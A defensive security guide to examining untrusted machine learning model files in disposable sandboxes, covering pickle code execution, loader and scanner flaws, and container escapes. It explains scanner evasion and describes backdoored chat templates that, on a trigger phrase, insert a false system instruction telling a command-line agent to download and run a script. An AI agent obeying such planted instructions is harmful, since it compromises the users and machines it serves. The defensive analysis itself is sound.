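# Isolated triage of untrusted model files: disposable environments, denied egress and the records incident responders need

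## What can an untrusted model file do when it is opened?

Isolated triage is a first examination of a machine learning model from an unknown source before anyone uses it. An analyst opens the model's files in a sandbox that has no passwords, keys or internet access and is deleted afterward. The analyst then rejects the files, holds them for closer study, or approves them for a stated use. Security teams have long handled suspicious programs and email attachments this way. Model files need the same care because several common formats are partly programs.

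Triage records matter most to incident responders, who take over when an organisation suspects that an attacker has got in. Responders work out what entered, which machines it ran on and what it could reach from there, then remove it and replace any password or key it could have read. This work often starts months after the file arrived.

### What a model repository contains

People share models through hubs, websites where anyone can publish or download models. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on differences between programs that read pickle files. A model repository is the set of files published under one name on a hub. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. A configuration file, usually config.json, gives the architecture and its dimensions. Tokenizer files contain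 the rules for cutting text into the units the model reads. A chat template, itself a short program, turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Some repositories also include Python code for architectures that the standard libraries do not cover.

These files can cause harm at different stages. Downloading one copies bytes to a disk and doesn't by itself run anything. A user can still be harmed at this stage by unpacking an archive whose entries land outside the intended folder, or by following the repository's instructions. In May 2026, the Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter drew about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data and keys, but victims had to start a script by hand.

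Loading, also called deserialization, reads a model file into memory and builds a usable model from it. Inference runs the loaded model on an input. Most users never see where downloading ends and loading begins. With Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, a single call to from_pretrained fetches the configuration, weights and tokenizer, assembles the architecture and returns a finished model, as Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes. An analyst therefore has to separate the stages by downloading the files first, inspecting them, and loading them later somewhere else.

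### How reading a pickle calls a function

Pickle is Python's format for saved objects. Because a Python object can be almost anything, a pickle stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and the program that reads it carries them out in order. The program keeps a stack, a pile of values that the instructions add to or take from.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* works through two harmless examples. The first is a pickled sentence of text. It consists of five instructions: one gives the format version, one the length of the block that follows, one puts the sentence on the stack, one remembers it for reuse, and STOP hands back whatever lies on top. Nothing happens beyond the return of the sentence. The second example places a few more instructions in front of a similar pickle:

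1. GLOBAL names a module and a function inside it. The reader imports the module and puts the function on the stack. Here the function is Python's built-in exec, which runs a piece of text as code.
2. The next instructions put the function's argument on the stack, in this case one line of Python that prints a message, and wrap it in the form that a function call needs.
3. REDUCE takes the function and its argument off the stack, calls the one with the other, and leaves the result behind. The message appears on the screen at this moment.
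4. The five original instructions follow, and the user's program receives the sentence it expected.

A function call made by a pickle during loading finishes before the program receives the object, so any check on the loaded object comes too late. The user also sees a normal result. A pickle can only name functions that already exist on the machine, but these include exec, which can run any Python code the pickle supplies.

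Ordinary weight files use the same instructions, because rebuilding an array of numbers also takes function calls. When Hugging Face introduced an outside scanner on its hub, it noted in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious. An analyst therefore learns very little from finding REDUCE in a file, and much more from the name of the function it calls.

The documentation for Python's *pickle* module opens with a warning that the module is not secure and that users should unpickle only data they trust, but machine learning software adopted it anyway. The training firm 8kSec lists PyTorch's torch.load, joblib's loader and one mode of NumPy's loader among the functions that use pickle, along with many files ending in .bin, .pt, .pkl and .ckpt. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of safer loading, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format.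 Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to figures cited in *PickleFuzzer*.

Code that runs when a model file is loaded can tamper with the model as well as attack the machine. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) introduced this technique, which the security firm named Sleepy Pickle. The tampering harms the people who use the model's answers, and an analyst who watches only for stolen files or strange connections could miss it.

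### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

PyTorch, the library behind most of these files, saves a model as a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the archive stores the raw numbers in separate files, along with a small pickle called data.pkl that describes how to assemble them. A loader that reads only weights needs very few functions to do this.

PyTorch's weights-only loading (`weights_only=True`) replaces Python's ordinary pickle reader with a restricted one. The restricted reader imports nothing while it reads and calls only functions on an allowlist, mainly those that rebuild plain tensors (arrays of numbers) and the dictionaries that hold them. If the pickle refers to any other function, loading stops with an error.

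The setting was optional for years before PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki gave as one reason a recent case in which a ByteDance intern had planted code in model checkpoints to attack a large training cluster. The developer promised only an incremental gain in safety, which was a fair forecast for two reasons.

The first is that people turn the restriction off. Files that store a whole model object, rather than just its weights, now fail to load. The error message lists two options, the first of which is to set weights_only to False, with a warning to do so only for a trusted source. PyTorch's documentation recommends that setting for old checkpoints of this kind. About 15% of the pickle-based models in *PickleBall* could not load under restrictive policies, so such failures are fairly common. An analyst can guard against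 careless scripts by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1, which imposes the restriction on every call to torch.load.

Second, the restricted reader has had flaws of its own, including two relevant here that are publicly listed under CVE numbers.

- CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025, let a crafted file run commands even with weights_only=True. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it, according to the vulnerability database entry OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). The release that made the setting the default was thus also the first in which it kept out this attack. Anyone who had chosen the safe setting before then had less protection than they thought.
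- CVE-2026-24747, published in January 2026 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, is a memory error. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes. The reader applied a dictionary instruction to objects that were not dictionaries, and it failed to check the declared size of the stored numbers against the data in the archive. Either could corrupt memory and possibly let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 contains the fix.

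PyTorch's developers write that the restricted loading setting gives no protection against denial of service and that memory corruption might still be possible. An object can also load without error and cause damage later, for instance when other code uses a loaded list of positions to write outside allocated memory. PyTorch's reference page for *torch.load* shows the restriction as the default but still warns readers never to load data from an untrusted source. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, states that "Pytorch models are programs". It recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox and does not count a hostile model's behaviour as a vulnerability in PyTorch.

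### Code that arrives through the configuration

Besides the weights, a model's configuration file can also cause code to run. It can name Python files in the same repository that define the model's architecture, and Transformers runs them during loading if the user sets trust_remote_code=True. This remote model code is ordinary Python that runs with the user's full permissions, whatever the format of the weights. trust_remote_code is off by default, and many organisations base their policy on leaving it off.

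CVE-2026-4372 let a model's config file bypass that policy. Researchers at Pluto Security found that Transformers copied nearly every field of a downloaded config.json onto its internal configuration object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. One such field selects the routine that computes attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other. Since March 2025, the library had also been able to download these routines from the hub as Python packages called kernels. If the field's value looked like the name of a hub repository, the library downloaded and imported the package, which ran its code. It gave no warning, and trust_remote_code had no effect.

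The code was in a second repository, which makes triage harder. An analyst could have read every file in the model's own repository and found no code, only one odd line in a configuration file.

The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package. The narrower account is probably right, since the researchers identified the change that introduced the flaw. The difference hardly matters when deciding what to upgrade, but it matters a great deal to a responder working out which machines were exposed last winter.

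It is hard to say how many were exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package in the same period. The first number considerably overstates the danger, though the firm says the package is common on machines with graphics processors, where valuable data and credentials are often kept. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw in late May 2026, it listed no exploitation.

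Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, blocks two named internal fields and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one bullet point and gave no severity, and the public record followed 81 days later. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of permitted fields, and advises users to search stored `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`. Responders can do that only if the old files or a record of them still exist.

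Tokenizer files may also allow code execution. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer achieved it through small changes to a tokenizer.json file. The article does not explain the mechanism, so it supports little more than examining tokenizer files along with the other model files.

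### Graphs, layers and templates

Other libraries also mix data with instructions. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a complete program, made up of the model's weights and the graph of operations it performs. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI* (2026) rates it as inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly execute arbitrary Python. But some TensorFlow operations read and write files, and a graph that contains them will run them during inference, so a test that stops once the model has loaded will miss this.

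Keras, a library for assembling models from layers, has a Lambda layer that can hold any Python function. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites the advisory on these layers, CVE-2024-3660, as evidence that code execution is a problem for every format that mixes data with executable logic. Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that is meant to guarantee that loading a file never runs code from it, but this failed in CVE-2025-49655. Keras can wrap a PyTorch module as one of its own layers, and it loaded the wrapped module, which was stored as a pickle, even in safe mode.

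*AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, uses this flaw to show how to test a repair. The human-written tests checked for a specific error message, and they rejected two repairs that did stop the attack. The paper's own tests created a pickle whose only effect was to set a flag, ran it through every loading path, and checked whether the flag had changed. An analyst can use the same harmless test to check whether a loader's safe mode works.

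TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for running models without the original Python program, packs source code and pickles into one archive. Palo Alto Networks warns that suspicious code in either can execute automatically when the model runs.

A chat template runs at inference, each time a program prepares a conversation for the model. If the program that processes the template does not confine it properly, a hostile template can gain access to the machine. Even when confinement works, the template determines the exact text the model reads. Its author can add an instruction hidden from the user, perhaps one that is inserted only when a certain word appears. This causes no unusual system calls, because inserting text is a template's normal function.

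### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickled weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted variant, describes the layout as a short prefix, a header in JSON (a plain text format for structured data), and then the raw numbers. The header gives the position of each tensor in the file. The format has no instructions to import a module or call a function, so a correct reader has nothing to execute. This removes the pickle risk for the weight file. The PyTorch policy ranks safetensors as the safest format and the most restricted in what it can store.

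One remaining risk is a bug in the code that reads the file. For example, a header may declare a tensor larger than the data that follows. A reader that doesn't check the size may read or write past the end of its memory, and an attacker who controls the file may be able to influence what the program does next. The size mismatch in CVE-2026-24747 was this kind of error. Such bugs are rarer and harder to exploit than a pickle, but they can occur in a reader for any format, including GGUF, the single-file format popular for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file also contains a chat template and may have extra bytes hidden after the declared data.

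A second risk is the other files in the repository. The Transformers flaw could be exploited even when the weights were in safetensors format, and remote model code can run alongside such weights too. A third risk is the content of the weights. If someone has altered a model to give bad answers to certain questions, saving it as safetensors preserves the alteration. Converting a pickle to safetensors also requires reading the pickle, so the conversion should happen in the disposable environment.

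| Format or file | What can run at loading | What can run at inference | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Any function on the machine | Whatever the loading step left behind | Full compromise; an altered model |
| PyTorch file, weights-only | Allowlisted functions that rebuild tensors | Only the model's arithmetic | Memory errors, denial of service, users who switch the restriction off |
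| TorchScript | Steps that rebuild the pickled contents | Program code stored in the archive | Hostile code in either part |
| Keras | Functions or pickles inside layers, if safe mode is off or fails | Functions in Lambda layers | Flaws in safe mode; outdated versions |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Start-up operations in the graph | Graph operations, some of which touch files | Harm that appears only when the model runs |
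| safetensors | Nothing by design | Only the model's arithmetic | Errors in the reader; altered weights; other files in the repository |
| GGUF | Nothing by design | The embedded chat template | Errors in the reader; hidden instructions; altered weights |
| config.json and remote model code | Python files, if the user allows them | The same Python code | Flaws that bypass the user's refusal, such as CVE-2026-4372 |
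| Tokenizer files | Nothing by design | Rules for splitting text | Reported code execution through altered files |
| Chat template | Normally nothing | The template program, for each conversation | Hidden instructions; escape from a weak renderer |

### Should hubs ban pickle?

Although pickle causes much of the trouble, Hugging Face chose to allow it "for now" while reducing the risk, rather than ban it or do nothing. It explained the decision in a 2024 post about its work with the cloud security firm Wiz, whose researchers had used a pickle to run code inside the hub's own computing environment. Hugging Face reasoned that many uses are low-risk or experimental, and that people in the field should be able to keep the tools they choose. To reduce the risk, it scans uploads, puts warnings on suspicious files, promotes safetensors and isolates the systems on which models run. It did not rule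 out ending support later, and complained that large technology and security firms had contributed little to a solution.

Critics doubt that scanning is reliable enough for this policy. Early in 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had passed Picklescan, the hub's scanner. Picklescan worked from a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki argued that such a list cannot keep up with new threats, in an analysis quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. The scanner also checked first that a pickle was valid, whereas Python executes the instructions in order, so those before a defect still run. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's handling of broken files improved. The company's documentation says the scan is not completely foolproof.

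An allowlist names the functions a model may call and refuses everything else, which makes it stricter than a blocklist but less strict than a ban. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) adds this check to the firm's pickle analysis tool. *PickleBall* derives a separate list for each machine learning library from the library's source code. Its lists rejected every malicious model in the test set but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, so a hub that enforced rules this strict could lose users. The perfect rejection rate applies only to the malicious models in that set, and an attacker could still try to do harm by combining functions that the list permits.

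The critics of blocklists have the stronger argument. The evidence for banning pickle files from the hub is less clear. A ban would end the simplest attack on careless users, but it would make many existing models unavailable and would not have stopped attacks using CVE-2026-4372, which needed only a line of configuration. Without waiting for the hub to decide, an organisation that receives models can refuse pickle in production, as Hugging Face recommends, and send exceptions to triage.

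## What can be learned from the file without loading it?

Static inspection means examining a file without loading or running it. Most of the steps take seconds or minutes, and the early results help the analyst choose later steps. A digest may show that a colleague has already examined the file, and a pickle scanner is useful only if the analyst knows the file contains a pickle.

### Digests and file formats

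The analyst starts by computing a digest of every file in the repository. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, usually a SHA-256 value, and it changes if any byte changes. For example, one user's copy of the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is listed on Hugging Face's *GPT-2 / model.safetensors*. It has the same digest as the official file on Hugging Face, so an analyst who has examined one need not examine the other. Another upload, *gpt2 / model.safetensors*, has the same listed size of 548 MB but a different digest, so its contents differ from the official file's. The digest doesn't show where they differ or whether either file is safe.

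Next comes the real format, which the first bytes usually give away:

- A GGUF file begins with the four letters GGUF, according to the format's specification in Debian's *gguf.md*.
- A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header itself must begin with an opening brace, as Docs.rs documents.
- A current PyTorch file begins with the letters PK, like any ZIP archive.
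- Most bare pickles begin with the hexadecimal byte 80 and a version number.

A file's extension is a poor guide to whether it is a pickle. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle from popular Hugging Face repositories. The hub had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them. When the researchers tested these, 685 were pickles and 580 were not.

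A file may also be valid in two formats at once. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that anyone could append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. Two programs could then read the same file as two different models. The format now forbids this. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* explains that the tensors must cover the whole data area without holes. An analyst can check that the file size equals eight bytes for the opening field, plus the header length, plus the end offset of the farthest tensor.

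### Does the size fit the model?

The expected size of a weight file is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Ordinary 32-bit numbers take four bytes, and the two common 16-bit types (F16 and BF16) take two. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* lists 176,247,271,424 BF16 parameters for the language model BLOOM. At two bytes each, they take 352,494,542,848 bytes. A copy of the same documentation at BOINC AI shows the same total in BLOOM's index.

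The official GPT-2 file is 50 MB larger than the model's configuration implies. The configuration specifies a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, a width of 768, 12 layers and 1,024 positions. These dimensions imply 124,439,808 trained parameters, or about 498 MB at four bytes each. The file's header lists 137,022,720 numbers, which is 12,582,912 more. The excess is exactly 12 × 1,024 × 1,024 because each of the 12 layers also stores a mask, a fixed table of which positions can use information from which others.

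Hugging Face has other GPT-2 files of different sizes, and the same arithmetic offers an explanation for each.

| GPT-2 file | Listed size | Calculation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Official weights | 548 MB | 137,022,720 × 4 = 548,090,880 bytes |
| A user's fine-tuned version, *gpt2-wikitext2* | 510 MB | Trained parameters × 4, plus masks at one byte per entry = 510,342,144 bytes |
| An earlier conversion, *gpt2 / model.safetensors* | 665 MB | As in the row above, plus a second copy of the vocabulary table = 664,731,648 bytes |

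A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the header before drawing a conclusion. If the header lists the extra tensors and the architecture uses them, the analyst can move on. Otherwise, the file holds something else or the model is misnamed.

The comparison also works for single tensors. One entry in GPT-2's header lists 768 four-byte numbers between positions 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, a span of 3,072 bytes, which is the expected size. Compressed formats pack weights into blocks with shared scaling factors, so the analyst has to calculate the expected size by multiplying the number of blocks by the size of each.

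A size check cannot detect altered values, because a changed number takes up as much space as the original. Detecting a small addition requires the exact number of bytes, because the sizes shown on a web page are too coarse to reveal it.

### Where a GGUF file should end

A GGUF file has a header, metadata, a table of tensors, some padding and then the weights. The table gives each tensor's dimensions, number type and offset, its distance from the start of the data section. These determine where the file should end:

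1. Find the byte where the tensor table ends and round it up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 unless the metadata sets another value. The data section starts there.
2. For every tensor, compute the size and add the offset. Keep the largest result, since the farthest tensor need not be the last one in the table.
3. Add the two numbers and compare the sum with the file's exact size.

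Suppose the table ends at byte 1,000,010 and the alignment is 32. The data section then starts at byte 1,000,032. The farthest tensor has an offset of 4,000,000,000 and holds 32,768,000 two-byte numbers, so it ends 4,065,536,000 bytes into the section, and the model data should end at byte 4,066,536,032. If the file is 4,067,060,320 bytes long, 524,288 bytes are unexplained. That is about 0.01% of the file, too little to change the 4.07 GB size a web page would list.

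Some programs also pad the last tensor, which at this alignment adds at most 31 zero bytes. The format gives no reason for more trailing bytes than that, or for nonzero ones. The same table shows gaps between tensors that are wider than padding requires.

Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the last tensor, so a model with extra content there still behaves normally. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports finding a Windows program there in the Mir2k models. Antivirus software can miss such content if it is compressed, but comparing the file's size with the calculated end of the last tensor doesn't depend on recognising the content. The gguf-dump tool from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, prints the start of the data section and the tensor offsets, according to GitLink's *Gguf dump start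 data offset via --data-offset and some extra refactor*. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, finds the extra bytes and can rebuild the file without them.

A tensor may also extend past the end of the file. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama, another program for running local models, did not detect this and read into neighbouring memory. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, probably affected more than 300,000 servers. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the memory could include API keys and users' conversations.

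The check has to compute tensor sizes correctly. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes a flaw in llama.cpp in which certain tensor dimensions produced a number too large for its variable, and the program continued with a wrong size. A checking script that relies on the same routine would repeat the mistake, but one that calculates the sizes with Python's ordinary integers would avoid it, because they have no such limit.

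### Functions, configuration and templates

If the file contains pickles, the analyst lists the functions and types that each one names. A disassembler such as Python's pickletools prints a pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face publishes a similar list of functions and types for many files. Its list for gpt2-wikitext2 has four entries: an ordered dictionary, a function that rebuilds tensors, a storage type for decimal numbers, and a storage type for true/false values. All four are ordinary, and the true/false type is consistent with the one-byte masks in the size calculation.

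An unfamiliar imported name takes more work to judge. Hugging Face's scanner flagged several imports in a popular model for the language library flair. *PickleBall* describes clearing the model by reading the pickle's operations and then the library's source code to confirm that it needed those imports. Few users will do that for every download. The arguments matter as well as the name, because the built-in function getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, appears in both attacks and ordinary image-recognition models. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their collection that the hub had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were from YOLO, a common family of image-recognition models, and used getattr to rebuild the model.

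The configuration is short enough to read in full. The analyst looks for entries that name Python files, other repositories, web addresses or internal settings, such as the field behind CVE-2026-4372. The analyst also needs to read every Python file in the repository, including those the configuration doesn't mention, because a pickle can import a file in the same directory. Importing a Python file runs its top-level code, including any harmful code above or below a harmless-looking class definition.

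A requirements.txt file lists packages for the user to install, any of which can bring in further code. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found 31 such files among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. They are rare enough to justify checking each one. The analyst should also read the repository's instructions for commands that switch off a protection or install something.

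A GGUF file stores the chat template in its metadata under tokenizer.chat_template, while other formats usually keep it in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. A normal template loops over the messages and marks who wrote each one. It rarely needs to check what a message says, so a condition that checks for a particular phrase is suspicious, as is any long passage of English addressed to the model. Düzgün found both in models from an uploader called timdedid. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction telling an agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

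The quickest way to find such additions is to compare the template with the original publisher's. Legitimate templates also contain default instructions and complicated tool handling, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. If a repository has several copies of the template, the analyst should compare all of them.

### Blocklists, allowlists and context

Organisations use scanners because reading thousands of files by hand is impractical. ModelScan uses a blocklist, so it passes functions that aren't on the list. Fickling scans files against an allowlist. Weights-only loading and PickleBall enforce an allowlist while the file loads, so they belong in the disposable environment. Picklescan combines a blocklist with an allowlist. A context-aware scanner also checks what the pickle does with a function before classifying it.

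PickleBall builds its list for a library by starting with the class of model that the library is meant to return. If the class defines its own method for rebuilding an object, the analysis permits the function that the method returns and moves on to the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise it permits the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class until none are left. The result is a list of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of those it may call, with 1,186 and 62 entries respectively for flair. When a pickle imports anything else, the loader substitutes an empty placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it, so many harmless models with leftover training data can still load.

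PickleBall rejected all 84 malicious models in a test that also included 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It failed to load 51 of the harmless models. Two YOLO libraries accounted for 44 of these failures, mainly because their models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. In the other 14 libraries, 7 of 189 models failed. PyTorch's weights-only loading also blocked every malicious model but refused 95 harmless ones. PickleBall requires the user to name the library and model class in advance, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries before PickleBall could analyze them.

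DITTO, a context-aware scanner published in October 2026, lets the normal machine learning library locate the pickles in a file, then intercepts them before Python's pickle reader runs. It works through the pickles' instructions itself, but records a symbol instead of carrying out each risky import, call or change. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 states to 404, and gives the rest to a language model that judges whether the file is malicious.

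Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It read every file, caught all 92 malicious models and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. It took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners.

These figures make DITTO look somewhat better than it is, because 715 of the 1,051 test files came from the researchers' own study of where existing scanners fail. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. A hostile file could also contain text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is not enough evidence to rely on. Its default setup sends data to an outside service, so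 an analyst working without internet access must either use a local model or first move the record out of the sandbox.

ShadowPickle (July 2026) tests a weakness that better lists alone cannot fix. Its pickles depend on Python code outside the weight file: a package from the public index PyPI, a Python file that comes with the model, or a package that replaces a standard Python module. The researchers made 1,000 malicious models of each type and compared the results with those for 3,000 harmless models.

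Picklescan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling flagged all of them, but also 2,834 harmless ones. Weights-only loading blocked all models of the first two types, but only 39 of the 1,000 that relied on a replaced module, because an allowlist checks a function's name and not whether the code behind it is genuine. ModelTracer, which loads each file and monitors its system calls, did best, with 2,681 detections and no false alarms.

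The researchers used only 20 payloads for each type, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The attack also works only if the victim installs a package or downloads an additional file. An analyst can remove much of the danger by scanning and loading model files in a fresh Python installation, and by examining a repository's requirements before installing them there.

The table compares the three experiments. The percentages from DITTO count only files that the tool could read.

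| Tool | How it decides | *PickleBall* test | DITTO test | ShadowPickle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | Missed 9 of 84; 16 false alarms | Missed 8.4%; 4.9% false alarms; 218 files unread | Missed all 3,000; no false alarms |
| Picklescan | Both lists | Not tested | Missed none; 28.7% false alarms; 18 files unread | Missed all 3,000; no false alarms |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Not tested | Missed 1.2%; 99.5% false alarms; 12 files unread | Missed none; 2,834 false alarms |
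| Weights-only loading | Fixed allowlist | Missed none; refused 95 of 252 | Not tested | Missed 961; refused 54 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist per library | Missed none; refused 51 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Context | Not tested | Missed none; 0.7% false alarms | Not tested |

The choice of test files explains some of the contradictions. Picklescan raised no false alarms in the ShadowPickle experiment, but the researchers had checked their harmless models against the hub's scanners, which include Picklescan. The 28.7% in the DITTO test is probably closer to what an analyst would see on difficult files, but too high for everyday ones.

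A blocklist is still useful in triage for quickly rejecting known attacks. An allowlist leaves someone with a queue of harmless models to examine. Context-aware scanning could shorten that queue, but DITTO's results need confirmation on files its developers did not select.

### Why the scanner belongs in the sandbox

A program that inspects a hostile file has to read it, so it can have the same kinds of bugs as a program that loads it. llama.cpp has a poor record here. OSV's entry for *CVE-2025-53630* describes a GGUF flaw that allowed reading and writing outside allocated memory. The fix was incomplete, and a later bug in the same function let an attacker write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of a buffer, according to Intruder. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* lists ten more vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of them still unfixed on June 1, 2026.

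Inspection tools can also be vulnerable. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python reader that many people use to examine GGUF files. The reader accepts any number of tensor dimensions, where the main program allows up to four, and an absurdly large value can make it try to read about 32 GiB. An AI agent found the flaw during an automated audit, and the advisory appeared the same day. Some of its other entries are speculative. An analyst might choose this reader to avoid loading the model, so it should run inside the disposable environment, with limits on memory and time.

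The limits will sometimes stop a scan, and an unfinished scan must count as "hold". A scanner may also fail to reach a correct verdict because the file uses a function that is not on the list, because it can't unpack the file's container, or because it crashes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a GGUF file of less than 1 KB that can bring down an entire Ollama server. An analyst can't tell from the crash alone whether the file is damaged, unusual or hostile.

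Picklescan's miss rate in the DITTO experiment was zero, but that rate counted only the files it could read. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to read seven malicious files with unusual packaging. A script that treated "no alarm" as "clean" would have admitted all seven.

Hubs also leave some files without a scan result. Of the 685 pickles in Qin and colleagues' survey that had no valid scan result, the most popular came from IBM's Granite repositories and had 2.6 million downloads a month. The Chinese hub OpenCSG has a scanner, but it never scanned the test models that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded. A script that automates triage should require a finished report for every file on the digest list, including each pickle inside an archive, and hold the repository if any report is missing.

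## What kind of disposable environment should the file be loaded in?

Code hidden in a model file may run when an analyst scans or loads the file. The damage it can do depends on what separates the environment from the host, the computer running it. An ordinary container gives some protection and a virtual machine gives more, but researchers broke out of both in 2025 and 2026, mostly through connections that a triage environment doesn't need.

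### Six kinds of boundary

A program uses system calls to request files, memory and connections from the operating system's kernel. The boundaries below differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose to the sample, meaning the model file under examination and any code it starts.

| Boundary | What the sample shares with the host | What an attacker would have to break |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, installed software and every file the rules permit | The rules or the kernel |
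| Ordinary container | The kernel | The container's restrictions, the program that starts it, or the kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, through far fewer system calls | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | The processor, the host's virtualisation code and a few virtual devices | The virtualisation code or a virtual device |
| Full virtual machine | The same, usually with more virtual devices | The same |
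| Separate physical machine | Only the network or disks that connect it to other machines | Another machine, through one of those connections |

A restricted process is an ordinary program with limits on what it may do. On Linux, seccomp filters its system calls, Landlock limits the files it can open, and namespaces give it a separate view of the system's processes and network. The documentation for Syd, a tool that combines these features, says most of them have a reputation for being brittle and hard to use. The rules must let PyTorch load a model without exposing the analyst's files.

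A container uses similar features but brings its own set of files, which hides the host's from the sample. Its root user has only some of the usual privileges. Oracle's *Security Recommendations* list 12 kernel privileges that a container gets by default, including permission to change a file's owner. Reading a model file requires none of them, so the analyst can remove all 12.

gVisor, developed at Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the sample's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. Some software runs slowly or not at all under gVisor, but it works on rented servers that don't allow virtual machines.

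A virtual machine gives the sample its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker keeps the machine small by offering few virtual devices. Kata Containers starts each container, or group of related containers, inside such a machine. According to Red Hat's *Supercharging AI isolation* (2025), small virtual machines start in less than a second, so startup time is a weak reason to prefer a plain container.

A full virtual machine isn't clearly more secure than a small one, because each extra virtual device adds code that an attacker could exploit. But it is more flexible. For instance, it can run Windows, which an analyst would need to watch a Windows program hidden in a GGUF file. Setting one up need not be difficult, since crun-vm lets analysts start a full virtual machine with the usual commands of the container tools Podman and Docker.

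A separate physical machine gives the strongest boundary if nothing connects it to other systems. But it is slow to restore, and wiping the disk doesn't remove changes to the firmware, the software built into the hardware.

### Escapes in 2025 and 2026

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use runc by default to start containers on Linux, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). In November 2025, runc's maintainers fixed three flaws that let a container take over the host. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that all three bypassed runc's limits on writing to the special files that control the kernel.

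The attacks depended on starting the container with custom mounts, which attach extra files or folders. A malicious container image or build file can supply the settings for these mounts, but a model file can't if the analyst loads it in a container built from trusted parts. Analysts should therefore build their own image and ignore any that comes with the model.

Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which even the program that starts the container has no root privileges on the host. They block most of the harmful writes in the third flaw, which SELinux and AppArmor rules can't fully stop. The developers of LXC, another container system, go further and consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure. A user namespace can map root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host.

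CVE-2025-23266 also affects container startup. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's graphics processors, runs routines while preparing each container. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) describes a flaw in these routines that could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that the security firm Wiz found the flaw, which gave full root access to the host. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions.

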